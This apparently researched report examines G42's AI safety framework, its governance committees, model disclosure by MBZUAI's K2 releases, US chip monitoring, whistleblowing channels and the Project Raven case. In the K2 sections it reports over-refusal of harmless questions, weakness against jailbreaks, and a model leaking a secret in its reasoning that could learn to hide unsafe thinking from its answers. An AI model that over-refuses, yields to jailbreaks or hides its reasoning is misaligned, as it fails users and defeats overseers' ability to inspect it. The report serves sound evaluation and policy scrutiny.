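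This is a sensible shortcut for a company whose models trail the leaders, since a costly study of a weaker model would probably find nothing. But it relies on the other organisation having tested properly and on the benchmarks covering the ability that matters. A model could do badly on general hacking tests and still be very good at attacking one kind of industrial equipment that the tests leave out.

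If the first tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, G42 promises a more detailed study. Testers then try to bring out the model's full ability by rewording their requests, training it further and giving it software tools. They also try to get past its refusals, because a model that refuses in a test may still help an attacker who knows how to ask. G42 may test models in Arabic or Hindi if it built them for those languages. This is useful because safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages.

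### Levels of protection

G42 pairs its thresholds with two four-level scales of protection. Deployment levels limit what users can get from a released product, and security levels protect the model's weights from theft.

| Level | What a released product must withstand | How well G42 must protect the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special requirement | No special requirement, and open release is possible |
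| 2 | A determined user who wants weapons advice or automated cyberattacks | Theft by criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups is "highly unlikely" |
| 3 | Sophisticated attempts at misuse | Security resists concerted attempts at theft with state support |
| 4 | Concerted attempts at misuse with state support | Security resists concerted attempts at theft with state support |

At deployment level 2, G42 plans to filter users' requests and watch for unusual behaviour in real time. Deployment level 3 adds a gradual release and tests in which people deliberately attack the safeguards. Security level 3 requires encryption of the model weights and approval from several people for access to them. The wording for security levels 3 and 4 is nearly identical, so it is hard to tell what G42 would have to add for its most dangerous models.

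The framework then has two rules for what happens if G42 can't provide the protection that a model needs:

- If it can't reach the necessary deployment level, it must restrict the model's deployment.
- If it can't reach the necessary security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities.

The pause rule is the stronger of the two, because "restrict" could mean cancelling a release or just selling the model to fewer customers.

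G42 promises to write a more advanced threshold with stricter protections, for example level 3 on both scales, once a model has crossed an existing one. Some flexibility is reasonable, because nobody can foresee every ability of a future model. But this approach means G42 will write the rules for its most dangerous models when it already has one that is nearly as dangerous and probably wants to use it.

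G42's deployment levels apply only to products it deploys externally, as The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) also noted. By contrast, OpenAI's framework covers important AI agents that only its own staff use, and Google DeepMind requires a review before some large internal deployments.

The gap matters more at a company with G42's leadership because a security service may want a model only for its own use. If G42 staff ran the model on the service's behalf, G42 could argue that it had not deployed the model externally. The deployment levels are also meant to keep dangerous abilities from "bad actors", which presumably does not include the company's own government.

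### Who applies the rules

The framework gives the job to a Frontier AI Governance Board with four members, all of whom hold posts at G42. Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, named them: Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer; Adele O'Herlihy, head of responsible AI; Alexander Trafton, head of technology risk; and Martin Edelman, the general counsel. Edelman also sits on the company's main board, so at least one member could take a safety dispute among the managers directly to Tahnoon.

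The Governance Board reviews G42's most capable models, investigates possible breaches and plans how to respond. It reports serious breaches to the Executive Leadership Committee, which must also approve any change to the framework.

By October 2025 the structure had grown. G42 now described four bodies, which deal with fairness and privacy as well as dangerous abilities:

- The responsible AI team assesses risks day to day and signs off projects.
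- The Review Committee evaluates AI products before development and again before release. It can ask for changes or extra safeguards and, "in extreme cases", halt a project.
- The Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee evaluates and approves the riskiest models and uses. It appears to be the Governance Board under a new name.
- The Executive Council sets priorities, approves policies and oversees the responsible AI team.

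Each business unit also has "ambassadors", trained employees who carry out risk assessments and advise their colleagues. The heads of the unit appoint them.

It is not entirely clear whose decision stands if these bodies disagree. The committees approve projects, but they also "inform" the responsible AI team, which gives the final sign-off. The rule is firmest at the start of a project, when the builders must work with the team to reduce any risk that either committee finds too high. If they fail, the project does not go ahead.

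G42 calls the Review Committee independent and says it has no conflict of interest with any team in the group. That may protect the committee from pressure by product managers with sales targets, but independence from the company's leaders would require more, such as members whom the chief executive can't dismiss.

### Where their authority ends

The Executive Council "derives its authority from the CEO", Peng Xiao. It can make recommendations to G42's board and report to shareholders, but its published duties don't give it the power to overrule Xiao. In October 2025 G42 wrote that the Council had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had not done much yet. The framework was then eight months old, and G42 had planned to set up its governance structures in the first six months.

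AI developers commonly give their executives strong powers. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on each release and can accept any remaining risk. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared, the chief executive shared such decisions with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw carrying out the policy.

G42 differs from OpenAI and Anthropic in who can check its executives. A safety committee of OpenAI's board can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the company's policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. G42's managers approve changes to its framework themselves. If they misuse that power, the body that could stop them is a board led by Tahnoon, who may have wanted the change himself.

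G42's business leaders can also ask for exceptions to the company's Responsible AI Policy, but they must get approval in advance through its company-wide risk process. A temporary exception lasts for a defined period, and someone must be responsible for bringing the project back into compliance by the end of it.

This process is better than letting people break rules quietly, because a written request leaves a record and a deadline makes it harder for a temporary exception to become permanent. But G42 does not name the person or committee that grants exceptions, or list any rule that cannot be waived. The frontier framework is one of twenty-three initiatives under the Responsible AI Policy, so a leader could probably seek an exception to the framework's pause rule.

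### An invented case

Suppose a unit of G42 wants to build a model that finds flaws in power station software. Station operators could use it to repair their systems, and an intelligence service could use it to attack someone else's. Under G42's published rules, the project would go through six stages, and a senior official such as Tahnoon could get his way at each one.

1. **Proposal.** The unit describes how it will use the model, and its ambassador assesses the risks. If the unit presents the model as a maintenance tool, the frontier committee may never see it. An official who wants the model quickly could encourage that description, and the ambassador would have to contradict the managers who appointed him.

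2. **Review before development.** The frontier committee sees the proposal after all and judges it too dangerous. The builders can't reduce the risk, so the project should end. The unit's leader can apply for an exception, and the official can support the application. He could also ask Xiao to overrule the committee, since its authority ultimately comes from him.

3. **Testing.** The project goes ahead, and a detailed study finds that the model has crossed the cyber threshold. The official could argue that the damage would be serious but not "critical". If the testers held firm, he could press the Executive Leadership Committee to change the threshold.

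4. **Security.** G42's engineers report that they can't protect the weights well enough, which should pause development. A national security adviser is unusually well placed to answer them. He can promise that the state will guard the data centre, and the committee may have no way of checking how good that protection is.

5. **Release.** The committees refuse to approve a public launch because users can get past the safeguards. The official might not need to overrule them at all. He could propose giving the model to a single government agency, and G42 could call that a restricted deployment.

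6. **Use.** The agency uses the model in a way that G42 never assessed. The Review Committee investigates and recommends corrective action, but a recommendation does not bind the agency, and the official can ignore it.

There is no public evidence that anything like this has happened at G42, but the written rules would not prevent it. Several of the official's moves would comply with the rules, which makes them harder to object to than an open order. Employees could object through G42's anonymous hotline, and the company has promised yearly outside audits, but neither can reverse a decision.

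G42's rules leave the decision to the chairman. If he backed the committee against the sales staff, the same chain of command could also improve safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner hopes.

### How the framework compares with others

The most detailed comparison of these documents is SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets a mark from 0 to 100 per cent, and four groups of criteria count equally towards the total. G42's framework came third of the twelve.

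| Group of criteria | G42 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 17% | 26% | 32% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 18% | 21% | 28% | 17% |
| Reducing risks | 24% | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| Governance | 38% | 49% | 35% | 20% |
| Overall | 24% | 34% | 33% | 18% |

All the scores are low, partly because the researchers hold a young industry to the standards of much older ones. G42 ranks as high as it does because of its governance score, which was second only to Anthropic's. It scored close to the median on the other three groups, and an average of those three alone would put it fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

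G42 was the only company with a dedicated risk committee of managers, for which it got 90 per cent. It got the same mark for promising annual external audits, but only 25 per cent for internal audit. It also scored highest on describing how secure its model weights should be at each level of danger. This gives some support to the idea that security-minded owners care about theft, but the support is limited because the score is for describing good security rather than achieving it.

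Two of G42's other marks match the weaknesses in the invented case. G42 was one of eight companies that got 25 per cent or less for having a clear policy for halting development, while the four best got 50 per cent. It was also one of nine that got 10 per cent or less for oversight by a risk committee of the board.

Stelling and colleagues gave G42 a score of 90 per cent for sharing information with outsiders, one of its best marks, in part because the company promises "more detailed information" to the UAE government. The score looks less impressive given that G42's chairman, Tahnoon, is a senior official in that government.

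SaferAI also had a stake in the result, because it helped write G42's framework. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasons for every mark so that others can check them. The conflict probably has little effect on marks for simple questions, such as whether a risk committee exists. But it may help explain why G42 did so well, since its advisers knew what SaferAI looks for in a framework.

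A bigger limitation is that the study scores documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a vague framework can score below one that ignores its excellent framework. The researchers mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a public summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had promised to share evaluation results. They also suggest that companies behind the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. That could well apply to G42, since a promise to pause development requires little of a company until its model comes close to the threshold.

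### Changes in 2026

G42 mentions no revision in 2026 in its web summary of the framework. This is weak evidence that the rules are unchanged, because a company can change its internal practice without updating a web page. G42 was originally due to reach the third and last phase, which involves continuous improvement and more work with outsiders, in February 2026.

Its competitors have since changed their rules. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had scored, and the new version no longer commits the company to pausing unilaterally. Anthropic explained its reasons at length. SaferAI found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without a clear justification.

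If G42 has not changed its framework, its written promise to pause is now firmer than Anthropic's. These changes also show that private companies rewrite their safety rules when the rules no longer suit them, so G42's power to do the same is not unusual. Outsiders could at least read and dispute Anthropic's reasons. G42 would need to be as open about any changes of its own for outsiders to judge whether they came from its engineers or from the state.

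### The Technology Innovation Institute

The Technology Innovation Institute, like G42, signed the Seoul commitments (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). But it had not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues did their study, more than a year after the pledge. METR's December 2025 list does not include it either.

Secrecy about security work might explain the institute's failure to publish a framework, but so might a lack of staff or interest. By METR's count, twenty organisations had made the Seoul pledge by December 2025 and twelve had published a framework. SaferAI's list of those without one also includes Mistral AI in France, Inflection AI in the United States and Zhipu AI in China. None of these is on the short list of developers that security officials might run, so a broken pledge is weak evidence of who controls a developer.

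The missing framework still matters because the institute has published the weights of many Falcon models, so anyone can download and run them. As METR points out, safeguards against misuse work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. If a published model turned out to be dangerous, the institute could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded. It therefore needs to decide before release which abilities would be too dangerous to publish, and it would use a framework to tell the public what it had decided.

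No comparable policy is available for the other candidates. METR's list contains no military university, state arms company or intelligence agency. Such organisations may have strict internal rules for AI, as many armed forces do for weapons and aircraft. But they never made the Seoul pledge and have no obvious reason to publish any rules they have.

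## What do they tell the public?

An AI developer can be very open about its models while saying almost nothing about itself. The Technology Innovation Institute, for example, has published the weights of many Falcon models but no safety framework.

A developer is open about a model when it publishes the weights, training data, training code and test results. To be open about its organisation, it must tell the public who decided to release the model, which projects it refused, what went wrong and who its customers are. An engineer in another country can use published weights to check whether a model helps with hacking, but can't learn from them whether the developer's own testers objected or whether an intelligence agency is using a stronger version.

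### K2 Think V2

In January 2026 G42, the American chip company Cerebras and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi launched K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-parameter model for mathematics, science and coding, according to the university's launch statement (MBZUAI, 2026). The release was one of the most open anywhere, as the university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) published the weights, training data, code and an account of the training method.

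Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, maintains an *Openness Index* that awards up to 18 points for this kind of openness. Six are for availability, meaning whether people can get the weights and use them commercially. The other twelve are for transparency about data, methods and code. K2 Think V2 gets 16 points, or 89 out of 100. It loses two because the licences on its training data require users to credit the source. In early December 2026 it still shared first place with thirteen other entries, all from IFM, the Allen Institute for AI and the Swiss AI Initiative. OpenAI's o3 model scores 6.

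None of the index's 18 points is for safety tests, incidents or governance, so a laboratory under military command could score 89 without revealing who was in charge. Artificial Analysis (2025) acknowledged when it launched the index that safety can be a good reason to withhold information, and it does not assume that a higher score is always better.

### The safety results

MBZUAI also published safety results, which many developers don't do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely report how their models perform on responsible-AI tests. The scores below come from MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), a technical post that accompanied the launch.

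| Area | What it includes | Safety score | MBZUAI's risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and public safety | Violence, hate, crime, medical advice | 98.20% | Low |
| Truthfulness and reliability | False or deceptive statements | 97.98% | Low |
| Societal alignment | Biased, discriminatory or toxic answers | 97.25% | Low |
| Data and infrastructure | Privacy, personal information, physical safety | 83.00% | Critical |

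MBZUAI deserves some credit for listing the four scores separately, because an average of about 94 per cent would hide the weak one. But it rated a risk "critical" and released the model anyway. Neither the post nor the model card, IFM's *K2 Think V2*, explains what a critical rating requires or who accepted the risk, though the card makes users "solely responsible" for what they do with the model.

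K2 Think V2 also refused 89.5 per cent of requests to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Even a perfect refusal rate would offer limited protection, because users can train the refusals out of a published model.

A refusal rate also doesn't show whether the model crosses G42's cyber threshold, which is based on a model's capabilities, not on how often it refuses requests. G42 helped release K2 Think V2, but the launch statement and the technical post don't mention G42's safety framework. The model would probably have passed G42's first, low-effort check because stronger models were already available. Even so, confirming that G42 had run the check would have provided the first public evidence that the framework was in use.

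IFM disclosed more about K2-V2, the model on which it built K2 Think V2. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *K2-V2*, tested that model with 14,700 prompts from 72 test sets, and it responded as they wanted 86.41 per cent of the time. It did well on openly harmful requests, with safety rates above 97 per cent in chemistry and biology, but much worse on jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's refusals. It was also too cautious with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python program, and scored 11 per cent on one set of these.

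The researchers also compared the model's step-by-step reasoning with its final answers. In one test, the model had to keep a password secret from anyone who didn't already know it. While checking a user's guess, it sometimes wrote the real password in its reasoning. MBZUAI's plain-language summary, *K2* (2025), warns that a model can think something unsafe "but learn to hide it in the final message".

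Daniel Kokotajlo wants developers to share findings like this. Outside researchers can also rerun the tests on the published model to check MBZUAI's results.

### Whose openness is it?

G42 probably wasn't responsible for the openness of K2 Think V2, so the model isn't good evidence that security-controlled developers can be open. IFM's own team wrote the technical post, and the launch statement doesn't explain what G42 contributed.

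MBZUAI has close ties to the UAE's civilian government. The UAE founded the university, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, and it is training 80,000 federal employees to work with AI agents. These ties do not show that security officials make the university's decisions. Academic researchers build their careers on publishing, which may explain the university's openness better than any policy of G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon.

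At most, the release shows that G42's leaders did not object to publishing a model of this strength. They may have published it for commercial reasons or for prestige. The launch statement presents the model as a milestone for the UAE's "technological sovereignty", and a country can't easily show the world a model it keeps secret. The same leaders might decide differently about a model useful for espionage.

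MBZUAI published even more in September 2026, when it released K2 Horizon, a family of six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), lists 21.6 terabytes of training data and 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. Researchers can use these to look for when a dangerous ability or bad habit appeared.

MBZUAI's (2026) launch announcement for K2 Horizon does not mention G42 and gives no safety results. The missing results mean little, because the launch statement for K2 Think V2 had none either, and MBZUAI published that model's results in a separate post.

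### What G42 leaves out

When G42 published its safety framework in February 2025, it promised a transparency report with "key safety insights and risk assessments", according to its PR Newswire release. In the October report, G42 describes how its staff assess risks but doesn't reproduce any assessments.

Most of the figures measure effort. For example, 92 per cent of full-time employees had completed basic training on AI risks and ethics, and G42 had a checklist of more than forty questions for AI systems that it buys from others. A reader who wanted to know whether the safety rules had ever changed a decision would find no answer, because G42 left out:

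- incidents, although it describes how employees should report them and who investigates;
- projects that its committees halted, delayed or changed;
- the results of any audit, internal or external;
- military and intelligence uses of its models, although it discusses uses in healthcare and energy.

Some of these gaps may have innocent explanations. The first yearly audit may not have taken place by then. G42 may have had no serious incidents, and its committees may not yet have found a project worth stopping. But nobody outside the company can tell whether these things didn't happen or G42 didn't publish them.

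G42 could fill several of the gaps at little risk. Its Review Committee keeps detailed records of its decisions, so the company could publish how many projects the committee has sent back or stopped. The public could then see whether safety concerns had ever led G42 to delay or give up a project, and hackers would learn nothing useful.

Military and intelligence work is harder to disclose because customers' names and project details may be secret. G42 could still state whether it accepts such work, which uses it rules out and who reviews the rest. Anthropic, for example, has made its two prohibitions public.

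G42 discloses that it keeps two repositories. The Model Repository tracks each model from the design stage, including its updates, tests and uses. High-risk or sensitive uses that need "a separate level of security" go into a Sensitive Use Case Repository.

There are good reasons for such an archive, since a hospital's AI system may involve patients' records and a detailed study of a power station's weaknesses would help an attacker. But intelligence work would be an obvious candidate too, and G42 doesn't explain who may open the archive or who decides what goes in. If only a few people can see the riskiest projects, most of G42's safety staff may know little more about them than the public does. G42 files all its risk assessments in a third repository so that its responsible AI team can spot patterns across models, which would help if those include assessments of the sensitive projects.

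G42 intended to update the report every year, so a second edition was due around October 2026. None seems to have appeared by early December. A two-month delay is minor, and G42 has also issued a *Responsible AI Compendium*. Its partner Microsoft has published a new edition of its own report, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). If G42 publishes a second edition, a single figure for incidents or halted projects would be more useful than another description of the committees.

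### Falcon and other models

The Technology Innovation Institute discloses less about Falcon than MBZUAI does about K2. Liu, Xing and colleagues class Falcon as "open-weight", meaning that its maker publishes the weights and design but not the data sources or most training details. They work for a competing laboratory and apply the label to about fifteen model families in one paragraph, so the label may be unfair to particular Falcon releases. It also doesn't show whether the institute tests its models for safety as thoroughly as IFM does.

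Outsiders can test Falcon themselves because they have the weights. But if they found that a model gave dangerous advice, they would have trouble tracing the problem to its training data.

G42's models are the only others from a confirmed security-controlled developer. In October 2025, G42 was still adding responsible-AI information to its model cards, alongside the technical details. This suggests the older cards were little help to anyone interested in safety.

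### What Washington can see

G42 plans to tell the US government far more about its chips than it tells the public about its models. In 2026, after the UAE joined Pax Silica, a US-led technology partnership, G42 announced a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. The system is meant to show continuously where G42's advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their users are authorised.

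The chips will run in a restricted computing environment where G42 screens staff, logs activity and separates users. G42 also wants to use cryptography to track the chips' work down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process.

G42 said it intended to do all this. The UAE Embassy now describes the system as a pilot that gives US partners a real-time view. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has called it a "voluntary framework" that "could allow American policymakers to have total transparency" about improper access. His use of "could" suggests that the system was not yet fully working when he spoke.

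Suppose a Chinese company rented G42's computers through a front company in Dubai. Monitoring of this kind might expose the company, because the work would come from an unauthorised user. But suppose instead that an authorised team at G42 used approved chips in an approved building to train a model that could attack power stations. American officials could confirm that the chips, location and users were approved, but they would not see the results of the model's safety tests or learn that G42's engineers had asked for a delay.

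The monitoring could still help indirectly with safety. A sudden rise in computing might alert officials to a large training run, and the logs might help investigators reconstruct an accident. But the system covers only American chips in G42's own facilities and is meant to enforce export controls.

The embassy writes that a 2024 agreement between G42 and Microsoft sets binding standards for responsible AI, cybersecurity and exports, but doesn't describe those standards.

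Unlike the members of Abu Dhabi's AI council, American officials don't answer to Tahnoon, and they can threaten to withhold chips. But they have little reason to publicise a problem at a company whose home country has committed $1.4 trillion to its partnership with the United States.

G42 agreed to this scrutiny because it needs the chips. Nobody with comparable power over the company has publicly demanded a list of its incidents. If the US government made such a list a condition of future exports, G42 would probably produce it, although the public might never see it.

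### Do private developers disclose more?

The best recent comparison of private companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The nine do not include G42 or the Technology Innovation Institute. Their omission is not a judgement on their safety, because the Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly for the capability of their models, while including at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

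| Developer | Overall grade | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | D- |

Private ownership doesn't guarantee disclosure. In these grades, openness about models also has little to do with openness about organisations. Anthropic keeps its weights secret and has the best grade for sharing information, while DeepSeek and Mistral publish weights and have the worst.

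The information grade is a rough measure. Its ten indicators include useful ones, such as incident reporting and whether a company publishes the instructions that shape its models' behaviour. But one indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that disclosed every accident could therefore still lose marks for disagreeing with that call.

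G42 would probably not rank last among AI developers for what it tells the public about safety. It has published a safety framework, which SaferAI ranked third of twelve, whereas DeepSeek and Mistral have not published a full one. However, the leading private developers disclose more about specific incidents. OpenAI, for instance, regularly reports on malicious uses of its models that it has disrupted, and G42's 2025 report contains nothing similar.

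The private companies are a poor model for G42 to copy on military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute added an indicator for military use this year, partly to examine how openly companies handle it. According to its report, journalists pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the model.

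A private developer may be unable to tell the public how its military customers use its models, because those customers haven't told it. Tahnoon, as national security adviser, is much better placed to find out how Emirati agencies use G42's models, but he also has more reason to keep that information secret.

The institute can't verify most of what companies tell it, and it admits that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor safety work. It fills some of the gaps with investigative journalism, which has revealed practices companies had not disclosed. Journalists have investigated G42's chips, its Chinese investments and its dealings with the CIA, but they have not yet reported any internal argument about whether a model was safe.

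## Can employees report a danger?

If G42's engineers have ever disagreed about whether a model was safe, the public will most likely hear about it from one of them. Transformer's late 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that whistleblowers may be the only way for outsiders to learn whether AI developers follow their voluntary safety standards, and that some dangers could appear long before a company releases anything.

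An employee's report only helps if four things are true:

1. The employee sees the problem.
2. The employee can lawfully tell someone about it.
3. Nobody punishes the employee afterwards.
4. The person who receives the report can act on it.

Security organisations make dangers harder to report. They divide secret work among small groups and tell each person only what the job requires. This limits what a spy can steal, but as a result an engineer may know that a model failed one test without knowing that it failed three others.

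A security clearance, the permission to handle secret material, restricts whom the engineer can tell. Cleared staff may discuss secret work only with other cleared people who need to know, which rules out most regulators, lawyers and journalists. The clearance also lets managers punish employees without dismissing them, because anyone who loses it can no longer do the job and will struggle to find similar work.

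Residence permits can have much the same effect. Most people who work in the UAE are foreigners, and most of them need an employer to sponsor their visa. An engineer who loses a job there has a limited time to find another sponsor or leave, unless they hold one of the long-term "golden" visas that don't depend on an employer. American companies have some of this power too. A foreigner on an H-1B visa, a common permit for skilled workers, gets up to 60 days after losing a job.

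Finally, the recipient needs authority over whoever caused the problem. At a security-controlled developer, that may be the person with the most authority.

### G42's hotline

An outside company, Convercent, runs a hotline for G42 called G42 Voice. Employees, contractors and outsiders can report a concern online or by phone. According to G42's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Convercent passes each report to selected people at G42 and to outside lawyers. The person reporting can stay completely anonymous, give their name to Convercent but not to G42, or give it to both. They can use a password to check on the case later and add details. G42 prohibits retaliation and promises to tell them when the investigation ends and whether it confirmed the concern.

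This is a respectable design, but G42 seems to have built it for ordinary corporate misconduct. The suggested categories include bribery, bullying, fraud and insider trading, but not dangerous AI. An engineer worried about a dangerous model could choose "Other" or type in a new category. The choice may matter because G42 assigns reports by category, so a warning about a model that helps hackers could go to someone who investigates expense fraud.

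In October 2025 G42 described the hotline as a channel for concerns about AI development and deployment. The company was still introducing separate procedures for reporting AI incidents. It also wants the "ambassadors" in its business units to spot problems early and report them directly to the responsible AI team. An engineer might find it easier to talk to an ambassador than to file a report, but wouldn't be anonymous.

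G42 does not publish the names or job titles of the people who read the reports, the number of reports it receives, or their outcomes. It also does not explain who would handle a complaint about the chief executive or the chairman. Its Whistleblowing and Non-Retaliation Policy is not public either. MBZUAI's *Whistleblowing Policy* (2024) is public and has sections on investigations and retaliation, so local custom doesn't seem to prevent an Abu Dhabi institution from publishing one.

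Having lawyers handle the reports is another weakness. Transformer criticises OpenAI for running its whistleblowing channels through its legal team, because the same lawyers would have to defend the company. The outside lawyers who read G42's reports presumably also work for G42. If G42's legal department reads them too, a warning about a safety board decision could reach Martin Edelman, the general counsel. He also sits on that board, so he would have a stake in the decision.

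G42 is not unusually secretive about this. When the Future of Life Institute examined eight leading developers in late 2025, only OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, though Anthropic was about to. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, wants companies to publish how often employees use their reporting channels and what happens after a report, but OpenAI had not promised to do so.

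The private companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that the staff who handle reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without permission. G42 has not published whether its investigators can do either.

The companies differ more on reports to outsiders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the institute that they broadly protect employees who go outside the company when internal channels fail. xAI said it protects only reports to a regulator. These are the companies' own descriptions, but G42 doesn't promise even this much in its published rules. Its *Code of Conduct* (2022) treats all company information as confidential, and employees may disclose it only as part of their official duties. The restriction continues after they leave.

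Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary, is more explicit. Its employees may not contact the media, government or regulators "unless authorised to do so", and they must pass government inquiries to the compliance or legal team. They must also report misconduct internally. In one training scenario, an employee sees a colleague copying customers' data onto a personal USB drive. Core42 expects the employee to question the transfer and report it, but not to investigate it or copy the data herself.

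Companies have good reasons for such rules, since they need to control who speaks for them and an amateur investigator can leak data or spoil evidence. But an engineer who follows the rules will have no copy of a failed safety test if a manager later denies that the test existed. And if G42 ignores the engineer's report, the engineer has no approved way to take it further, because G42 forwards reports to the authorities only when it thinks it should or the law requires it.

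### Going outside the company in the UAE

Emirati law makes it dangerous to go further. The penal code punishes people who reveal secrets they learned through their work, and treats disclosing defence secrets as a far more serious crime. A 2021 cybercrime law makes it an offence to obtain confidential government data without permission or to spread false news online. An ordinary commercial model is probably not a state secret. But the government could decide that a model used by its armed forces or intelligence services is one, and an engineer would have no safe way to find out in advance.

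The offence of spreading false news matters because whistleblowers are sometimes wrong. The four companies in the Future of Life Institute's survey protect people who report in good faith, even if they are mistaken, but an engineer in Abu Dhabi who published a mistaken warning could face prosecution. In 2018 an Emirati court sentenced Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist, to ten years in prison over his social media posts. Mansoor was a campaigner, not a company insider, but an engineer thinking of going public would remember his case.

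Other parts of the law help employees a little. People who know of a crime have a duty to report it, but building a dangerous model is not necessarily a crime. Employers may not keep their workers' passports or dismiss someone for making a serious complaint to the labour ministry that proves justified. However, compensation for such a dismissal is limited to three months' pay, and the ministry is hardly equipped to judge whether a model is dangerous.

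ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, has its own whistleblowing principles. It condemns retaliation against whistleblowers, including withheld promotions, harassment and physical harm, and wants the heads of each organisation to support this policy. It is not clear whether the principles cover any part of G42. Core42's contact address is on Yas Island, outside the zone, but the company could still be registered inside it.

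The natural official for a G42 employee to approach would be the minister responsible for AI, since G42 recognises that oversight lies with the UAE's "Ministry of AI". But the minister would have to act against a company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs.

### Project Raven

The closest known case is Project Raven, a hacking unit that worked for the UAE and employed former American spies. It did not build AI models and started years before G42 existed, but it shows what happened when an employee in Abu Dhabi objected to secret work for the state.

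*Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) traces the project to a 2009 contract, under which the UAE hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, to help it build its own version of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The US State Department licensed CyberPoint's work but prohibited it from targeting Americans. New recruits first heard that they would help defend Emirati networks, then learned in another briefing that the real job was hacking. The unit first targeted members of Islamic State, but its later targets included foreign governments, journalists and human rights activists.

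Some employees objected when the unit began to collect Americans' messages. They helped write a policy for handling such data, but the unit did not always follow it.

In late 2015 the UAE moved the project from CyberPoint to DarkMatter, the Emirati company that G42 later reportedly absorbed in part. Some of the Americans left. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023), others stayed for higher pay and worked at the same terminals in the same building. The move probably removed some of the people most likely to object, and it also removed a legal safeguard. CyberPoint had warned Marc Baier, who became the senior American executive in DarkMatter's hacking group, that he would need his own licence, but he did not apply for one. The State Department later wrote that it would have refused permission for some of the work.

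DarkMatter was nominally a private company, but Baier took orders from the UAE government and reported back to it. Former members of the unit told Reuters that their superiors had promised them the US government approved of the work (Schectman and Bing, 2021, *Ex-U.S. intel operatives admit hacking American networks for UAE*). A junior employee would have struggled to check this, because a real approval might well have been secret too.

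Lori Stroud, a former NSA analyst, was one of those who stayed. She told her story to Reuters for its January 2019 investigation, *Inside the UAE's Secret Hacking Team of American Mercenaries*. In 2017 she found a page from an American's passport in the unit's files. Her superiors told her the unit had collected it by mistake and would delete it. She then searched a target list that was normally open only to Emirati staff but that she could still read as a lead analyst, and found more Americans, including journalists.

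An Emirati colleague rebuked her for looking at the list, and an American manager asked her to drop the matter. When she kept asking questions, her superiors put her on leave, took her phones and passport, and had her escorted from the building. She could not go home for two months. She then contacted the FBI. Former colleagues and internal emails supported much of her account.

Stroud discovered the targeting only because nobody had revoked her access to the list. In Abu Dhabi, she could take her concern only to the people who ran the programme, and they punished her for it. The FBI had the power to act, but she could not safely talk to its agents until she had left the country. An employee without a foreign government to turn to would have been worse off.

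In September 2021, more than four years after Stroud raised the alarm, Baier and two other former operatives, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, settled criminal charges in the United States. They admitted hacking American computer networks and exporting hacking tools without permission. One tool, Karma, could break into an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything.

The three men agreed to pay $1.685 million between them and to cooperate with prosecutors, according to Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*. They also had to cut ties with Emirati intelligence agencies, as SecurityWeek reported, and promise never to seek an American security clearance again. In return, prosecutors would drop the charges after three years. The State Department separately banned Baier from the arms export trade for three years. None of the charges concerned DarkMatter's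 treatment of Stroud.

Van Grack, a former senior Justice Department official, and Folio consider these terms extraordinarily lenient. They think prosecutors would have had trouble proving that the men knew they were breaking the law, partly because so many other Americans had done similar work. They also note that former members who cooperated with the investigation do not appear to have faced charges, which gives others a reason to come forward. Stroud gave journalists most of the credit for exposing the case.

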